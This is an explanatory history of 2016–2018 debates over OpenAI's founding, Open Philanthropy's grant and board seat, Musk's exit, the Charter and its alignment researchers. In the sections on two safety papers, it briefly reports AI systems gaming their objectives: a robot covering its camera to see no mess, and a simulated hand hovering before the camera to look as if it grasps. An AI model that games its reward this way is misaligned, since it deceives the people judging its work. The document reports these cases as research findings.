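A third team increases the danger because each team now expects to win only a third of the time. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so each team has less reason to be careful. This is Hoffman's point about OpenAI and DeepMind. But a newcomer that made everyone friendlier could reduce the danger, since three teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than two with an enmity of 1. For a third team to have this effect, average enmity would have to fall by more than a third.

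Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster can rise from 50 percent to 67 percent when two hostile teams know exactly how capable they both are. An impressive publication might therefore intensify a race even if nobody copies it. But they also listed sharing discoveries as one way to build trust and reduce enmity, so the model doesn't settle whether OpenAI should publish. LessWrong users discussed the model that spring in a thread called *AI arms race*, and one of them suggested adding a government regulator.

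### The replies

Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, replied in a comment on Hoffman's post. He agreed that coordination gets harder as the number of groups grows, but thought it nearly as plausible that adding one sufficiently well-intentioned group would help. He asked whether Hoffman, in Musk's position and sharing Musk's belief that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, would really have left AI to them and hoped for the best, and what he would have done instead. Christiano thought the actual disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well.

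In the model's terms, Christiano was betting on lower enmity. This was a reasonable bet for someone who knew the researchers at both labs. That June, a commenter pointed out that OpenAI and DeepMind had published safety research together. But Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI largely because they didn't trust Google with AI, which made a friendly relationship between the labs less likely.

Christiano also thought that openness in 2017 had little effect on alignment, because hardware and skilled researchers would matter far more to future competitors than access to that year's results. He would have preferred OpenAI to talk about openness differently, and conceded that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment".

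Another commenter said that Hoffman had the facts wrong, because Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups older than OpenAI. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind, and said Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same mistake. The presence of these other groups weakens his argument about the race, because in the model a third hostile team raises the risk from 50 percent to 67, but a seventh raises it only from 83 percent to 86. Andrew Schreiber thought DeepMind had done much more than OpenAI to start a race, by humiliating the best Go players in Korea and China with its program AlphaGo. If so, the field was less calm during DeepMind's long lead than Hoffman supposed.

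On LessWrong, a commenter under *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* asked why the race would be between two companies rather than between secret projects of the American and Chinese governments, which closing OpenAI would not affect. Someone replied that closing it might still help, because a few governments that know they are each other's only rivals can negotiate, while many capable secret labs can't. That is a good reply only if those labs lack published research rather than computers, which Christiano thought they lacked.

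Others repeated the founders' argument that OpenAI would protect against a monopoly on AI. One of them thought OpenAI had never been meant to solve alignment, but also doubted that another California lab, subject to the same American laws, would prevent a monopoly. Another commenter expected OpenAI's largest effects to be indirect. This commenter thought it might bring powerful AI slightly closer, which was modestly bad or perhaps slightly good, but would also influence the culture of AI research, which was "a fairly big positive".

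Sarah Constantin developed the other half of Hoffman's dilemma. She distinguished the original problem, making even a self-improving superintelligence provably safe, from Christiano's project of controlling systems built with ordinary machine learning. She didn't object to starting with the easier problem. But OpenAI was the most visible institution in the field, and she feared that the grant would persuade technical people that the easier problem was the whole problem. They had an incentive to believe this, because then they could work on safety without risking their careers. Christiano replied that MIRI objected to his approach because it thought the approach couldn't work, not because it was too easy. He put the approach's chances of working at roughly even.

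Constantin also wrote that "from the outside, this looks like nepotism". She was fine with finding grantees through friends but objected to skipping an impersonal test afterward. Elizabeth, who blogs as Aceso Under Glass and disclosed that she was a friend of Amodei's, replied that the other major labs belonged to companies or governments and couldn't take donations. Hoffman said that the personal ties alone wouldn't have bothered him, and that MIRI's grant had involved just as many. He worried more about a strategy of trying to influence whoever already had the most money by giving them more.

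### What machine learning researchers thought of rationalists

The longest discussion in the LessWrong thread began when a commenter described a friend in a leading machine learning group who was more afraid of being murdered by rationalists than of superintelligence. The commenter said most researchers saw people worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi". Someone, apparently Hoffman, replied by begging anyone considering violence against AI researchers not to attempt it, because a race between frightened people would be even worse.

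An anonymous programmer then reported receiving death threats from LessWrong users, including one made in person by somebody who promised to kill the programmer if their AI project got too far. Another user suspected a hoax and demanded names and evidence. The programmer refused, not wanting to draw more attention to themselves, and nobody settled the matter. Someone who had worked at a machine learning startup wrote that people there had debated superintelligence over lunch and expected it to matter eventually. But their models struggled with basic language tasks, and they couldn't imagine how such systems would suddenly become dangerous.

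The tangent bears on the grant because several of OpenAI's defenders said that researchers who wouldn't listen to MIRI might listen to colleagues at a lab that did excellent work. Open Philanthropy had raised a similar concern in 2016, when it wrote that MIRI's way of communicating often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment.

### The price of a board seat

Some people thought that Open Philanthropy had got its OpenAI board seat at a bargain, because $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disagreed. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously the approval of an organization with a reputation as a careful judge of AI safety.

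Elizabeth objected that Hoffman treated everything as social maneuvering without showing that it was. She suggested that OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and been willing to give him the board seat for free, but charged for it so that it could refuse other organizations. Alternatively, there might have been a good project that had to stay secret, or no other organization might have been able to use $30 million. Hoffman thought the first explanation was probably mostly true, but only a fuller version of his own. He replied to the second that anyone can claim to have secret plans, and to the third that it contradicted Open Philanthropy's own account.

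Another commenter, whom Hoffman called Alyssa, couldn't think of anyone who had concluded that OpenAI must be serious about safety because Open Philanthropy was working with it. Hoffman worried that people who arrived a year later would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, notice that the other grantees weren't complaining, and take their silence for agreement.

A commenter named Kelsey questioned the 3 percent figure. Donors had pledged the $1 billion, but OpenAI didn't necessarily have it, so $30 million might be a large part of what it could spend. Hoffman answered that in that case his first post applied, because the grant would substantially expand an organization he thought was increasing the danger.

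Kelsey was right about the money. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of around $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that, far more than 3 percent. This undermines the reasoning in Hoffman's second post and makes the objection in his first more serious.

He was still right that people read grants as endorsements, and Open Philanthropy thought so too. When it increased MIRI's funding in October, it said it had kept the 2016 grant small partly because a larger one "might signal a stronger endorsement from us than was warranted". His prediction of silence is harder to check. Years later, when forum users doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees ever criticized the leading AI companies, one of its employees posted a list of examples, but a couple of them were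 by journalists it had never funded.

In a longer essay that spring, Hoffman argued that Open Philanthropy had gone from finding good charities, to designing programs, to buying control of organizations without a specific program in mind. He said that at each step it had relied on trust it had not yet shown it deserved, and he compared this to a confidence game. Many readers liked the argument better than the comparison, and one asked him to cut an opening about Ponzi schemes because it made him sound as if he was alleging fraud. Another replied that a person can want a board seat because they have something useful to add, without claiming to know better than the managers. A more worried reader pointed out that investors can tolerate a secretive hedge fund because they see its returns, while nobody can measure the returns on reducing AI risk. Karnofsky said on Open Philanthropy's blog that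 Open Philanthropy had considered outsiders for the seat and that he was consulting other AI safety people heavily, but he declined to explain the choice.

### Later judgments

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. The main questions were whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI, and whether OpenAI was, or was at least becoming, a significant positive force. Open Philanthropy promised to do these reviews but didn't promise to publish them. In April 2024 its page about the grant still didn't include any reviews, and people who argued about the grant on the forums didn't cite any from elsewhere.

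Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later defended this one on the EA Forum. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He was plainly right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old, but as another user told him, few critics believed otherwise. They thought that OpenAI would have had less money or worse terms. Moskovitz answered that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner than 2019. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI down. He remembered Altman's attitude as an invitation to join in, without pressure, which fits Hoffman's suspicion that OpenAI valued the association more than the cash.

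Moskovitz could say little about what the board seat had achieved, except that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them. He wasn't sure what else he could legally share. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He said the grant was a separate question because much of its purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

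By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had lost its influence over OpenAI. Karnofsky had left the board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found a rival lab, Anthropic. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, who returned within days. A commenter under *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* pointed out that the two effective altruists who had been on the board were no longer there. Some forum users believed Open Philanthropy had never had a lasting right to the seat, and one thought losing it was a much worse mistake than buying it.

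In 2024 a LessWrong user proposed that nobody who helped recommend the grant should make decisions about AI safety again. The user argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety, that this had always been the likely outcome because people rarely turn down huge profits, and that decision-makers need to face consequences. One commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had wanted influence, not faster progress, and that a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. As an example, the commenter said that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would stay fired. Others feared that punishing people for risky grants would only make grantmakers timid. But someone pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", so it had not treated the grant only as a way to gain influence.

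One participant suggested that the fairest way to judge whether the mistake had been obvious was to check whether people had called it a mistake at the time. Hoffman and Constantin had done so within weeks. This shows that Open Philanthropy could have taken the objection seriously in 2017, but not that the answer was obvious, since informed people disagreed for sensible reasons.

Some people on both sides came to think that the $30 million had mattered less than the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI, and that they had gone there partly because the grant made it look respectable. One defender, who called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, guessed that these employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but still thought that having them there was probably worth it.

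## Alignment researchers at OpenAI, Musk's departure and the Charter

None of the people OpenAI named at its launch was known for work on alignment. By the time of Open Philanthropy's grant, it had hired Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both known for it. Critics could no longer say that nobody at OpenAI understood the problem, so they began to argue about whether such people could do any good there.

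### Amodei and Christiano

Amodei and Christiano both went to the July 2015 dinner in Menlo Park where Altman discussed starting a lab, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*, but neither joined at the launch. Amodei came from Google Brain in July 2016 to lead the work on safety. Christiano was an intern that year and joined full-time in January 2017, when OpenAI's *Team update* put the staff at 45. In an earlier post, also titled *Team update*, Brockman had listed him last among eight newcomers, as a Berkeley PhD student who "has written extensively about AI safety".

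LessWrong's readers knew Christiano much better. Hoffman, a former housemate, called him "one of the most careful and insightful AI safety thinkers I know of" in the essay where he accused OpenAI of making humanity less safe. Hoffman agreed that many people at OpenAI were sincerely worried about AI, but he couldn't see how their safety work and OpenAI's plan to publish advanced research made sense in one organization. He had talked to many people who tried to construct the best case for OpenAI, and none would say that they themselves thought the original idea had been good.

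Christiano's approach to alignment also differed from MIRI's. When MIRI (2016) took questions on the EA Forum that October, one of its researchers described an important disagreement with him about how hard it would be to align an AI without a correct theory of how it does abstract reasoning. Another said that MIRI would matter much less if universities and companies were already doing all the important safety research. Since MIRI's staff expected companies to leave some of this research undone, hiring Christiano did not make OpenAI a substitute for MIRI.

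### Two papers

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and Christiano wrote with several colleagues, came out in June 2016, shortly before Amodei joined OpenAI. It treated AI accidents as engineering problems that researchers could start on at once. Designers may give a system the wrong objective, so that a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't include avoiding damage, or covers its camera so that it sees no mess. The right objective may take too much time or effort to check often. Or the system may do harm while it is still learning, by trying something dangerous or meeting conditions unlike those it trained in.

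MIRI saw some overlap with its own interests, for example in preventing an AI from tampering with its own reward. But researchers could work on these problems without believing in superintelligence, which made the problems easier for the mainstream to take up. It also made them a good example of what Sarah Constantin feared in 2017, that people might mistake an easier problem for the whole one.

The second paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", came out in June 2017 and was joint work with DeepMind's safety team. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the score, and for many tasks nobody knows how. The researchers had people compare examples instead:

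1. The program acts in a game or a simulation.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behavior and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to score behavior so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. The first program trains to raise its score from the reward model, and the person compares new clips.

If the reward model gives the two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Equal totals give 50 percent, and a one-point lead for the first clip gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

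The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the real score, and people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the program did. The program could learn a complex new behavior from about an hour of human time. An obvious weakness was that it learned to do whatever won the judge's approval. One simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping.

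This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI later used it to make its language models follow instructions, including the ones behind ChatGPT. It is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research, because getting a model to do what people ask is alignment, at least in a modest sense, and also helps a company make a product it can sell.

### Influence from the inside

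A commenter on Hoffman's essay asked about the prospects of pushing OpenAI toward safety from within. The commenter suggested that perhaps Christiano didn't yet have enough influence there, and that a few more people like him would make a difference. The reply was pessimistic, putting the chance of good influence above zero only if everyone openly acknowledged that "no one credible" thought OpenAI's original mandate had promoted long-run safety.

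This is partly true, because employees who want to change a policy are in a stronger position if outsiders whom their colleagues respect publicly criticize it. But "only" is too strong, because OpenAI's leaders had privately doubted permanent openness since before the launch, and an employee can persuade a manager who already half agrees.

The commenter who raised the question had heard from people at OpenAI that it was less open than its name implied, and thought two of its free tools had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up AI. Gym, released in April 2016, let researchers test learning programs on standard tasks, and Universe, released that December, let them train AI on games, websites and ordinary software. But these releases might also improve OpenAI's reputation and so help it spread concern about safety. OpenAI abandoned Universe within about a year, so that tool can't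 have had much of either effect.

Another commenter doubted that OpenAI cared about safety even in a loose sense, because most of its papers were about making deep learning work better. As evidence, the commenter said Ian Goodfellow had gone back to Google because researchers there were more interested in the security of AI systems. Goodfellow, the inventor of generative adversarial networks, was a leading researcher on inputs that trick AI systems into mistakes.

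Goodfellow's own explanation was milder. He said he had left OpenAI at the end of February 2017 because his research had him working mostly with people at Google. Someone who had asked him in person then corrected the commenter, saying that OpenAI had few researchers in Goodfellow's area, that his daily collaborators were all at Google Brain, and that leaving was "a logistics decision, not a philosophical one". This refutes the claim about his motives, but one of the best-known people working on AI security had still found most of his colleagues outside OpenAI.

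OpenAI was still working on adversarial examples, the inputs Goodfellow studied. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August", but it did not. The following January, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. Both messages are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If OpenAI's leaders believed these predictions, the alignment researchers had persuaded them that safety mattered but not that it was a hard problem.

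The same emails contain two signs of influence that the forums couldn't have known about. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to raise money. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it and that he would consult the whole staff. OpenAI dropped the plan, but the safety team may not have been decisive. Musk had also refused to support the offering because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

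The other sign concerns Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's representative on the board. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, passed on Altman's account that Karnofsky was "irked" by a plan to make OpenAI a for-profit company. Karnofsky had possibly offered substantially more money if it stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. This account is second-hand, and Karnofsky had not committed to anything. But if it is accurate, he was doing what Open Philanthropy had bought the seat for, at least on this question. OpenAI still set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

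### Musk leaves the board

On 20 February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced several new donors and, in the same paragraph, that Elon Musk was leaving the board. It explained that Tesla, Musk's car company, was becoming more focused on AI, and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". It said he would continue to donate to OpenAI and advise it.

Two of the new supporters came from the rationalist and effective altruist world. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of existential risk work, became a donor. Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and hosted a podcast popular with LessWrong readers, became an adviser. The board now consisted of Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky. To forum readers who knew only this, OpenAI would have seemed to be moving closer to their community.

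The emails show a fight over who would control OpenAI. By the summer of 2017, its leaders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. In the negotiations that followed, he asked for more than half the equity in a new company and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected this to change quickly, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.

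Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AI dictatorship, including one under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and said it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that they should either start their own company or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

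OpenAI (2024) says that Musk wanted a for-profit company, failed to get control of it and left. The documents support much of this, including that Musk had registered a company for the purpose five days before the quarrel. OpenAI is less fair about January 2018, when it says Musk predicted failure unless OpenAI merged into Tesla. His email of 31 January did predict "certain failure", but it named a major expansion of OpenAI as one of two ways to avoid this. By the next morning he had decided that Tesla was the only way.

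Musk says Altman and Brockman betrayed a shared vision of OpenAI as a nonprofit working for everybody's benefit. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found for OpenAI after deliberating for less than two hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whose account is right. Musk said he would appeal.

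The explanation OpenAI gave in February 2018 for Musk's departure was true but incomplete. Musk did mean to pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but the explanation left out the quarrel and his view that OpenAI was failing, which donors and prospective employees would have wanted to know. In the thread under Hoffman's essay, one commenter had seriously wondered whether Musk founded OpenAI so that he could get in the way once AI became dangerous. Musk gave up his position within a year, which undermined that theory.

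Several LessWrong users who read the emails in 2024 were more interested in Altman. Zilis had reported that Altman found his colleagues' messaging "childish at times" and needed ten days away to decide how far he could trust them. One commenter found this a troubling response to people who had raised important concerns about power, but acknowledged that the emails might not reflect in-person conversations.

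### The Charter

Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter on 2 April 2018. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later, and OpenAI published it the following week. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The draft's definition referred to "creative work". OpenAI described the Charter as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organization.

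In the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This bears on Hoffman's complaint that OpenAI was reducing the lead that would have let DeepMind stop and check its work. A leader can be more careful if it expects its closest rival to stop competing. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger falls when a fully hostile team drops out, and the race ends when only one of two teams is left.

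The clause has several weaknesses. OpenAI would decide which projects counted as value-aligned. DeepMind was the most likely leader, and OpenAI's founders had privately described its head as a possible dictator. Outsiders may not be able to tell when a secretive project has an even chance of success, and in a hard takeoff perhaps nobody would know two years ahead. Until the clause took effect, OpenAI would continue the kind of competition Hoffman objected to. The Charter also commits it to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

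OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This position is close to what Bostrom and Krakovna had recommended in 2016, and by adopting it OpenAI conceded a good part of Scott Alexander's argument. But OpenAI set no threshold for withholding a result and named nobody to make the decision, so outsiders would find it hard to tell caution from commercial secrecy.

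Sutskever had told his co-founders in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced, so the Charter is not proof that the critics had persuaded OpenAI. The clause about assisting a rival also has a visible source within OpenAI. In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, two months before the draft, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said that OpenAI would not destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". He listed this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. The emails don't show that the forums' arguments reached the founders, but they may have done so through Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky, who were all in a position to argue for such clauses.

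Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, made another argument against publishing, unrelated to safety. He wrote to Musk in January 2018 that a lab too poor to compete with Google might be "making things worse" by publishing, because Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. Hoffman had worried instead about careless newcomers using OpenAI's papers.

The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) treated the Charter mainly as news that OpenAI wanted to build machines smarter than people. LessWrong users were still citing Hoffman's essay two months later, in an open thread and in a post about economic incentives for collaborating on AGI.

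OpenAI has since softened the promise to assist a rival. When it created its for-profit arm in March 2019, OpenAI cited the Charter and described itself as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors got nothing. This is weaker than the original promise because a merger needs the other side's consent and OpenAI said only that it was willing, not that it was committed. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems "before proceeding further", but he does not pledge to stop competing. He also writes that OpenAI wants to spread truly general AI as widely as it can, which sounds a lot like its founding announcement in December 2015.

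### What became of the insiders

Amodei did gain influence at OpenAI. He rose from leading its safety team to vice president of research, and he lists the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, among his achievements there. His rise complicates both sides of the 2017 argument, because someone who cared about safety had reached a senior position while greatly advancing the organization's capabilities.

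OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Altman wished him and "his co-founders" well with their new project, and a user asked what the project was. It was Anthropic, which was started by seven former OpenAI leaders and became one of OpenAI's main rivals. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

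On LessWrong, one user later cited Christiano's years at OpenAI as evidence that it had taken safety seriously. Another replied that most of its great safety researchers had since quit, and that they could probably have got jobs at DeepMind if OpenAI had never existed. The point about DeepMind is the stronger one, since people quit jobs for many reasons, but an organization deserves little credit for work that would have happened without it. A third user, comparing careers, thought a job at OpenAI was much more likely than independent research to advance capabilities, partly because independent researchers were less likely to achieve anything.

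Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when he joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the committee that oversees the company's safety practices.
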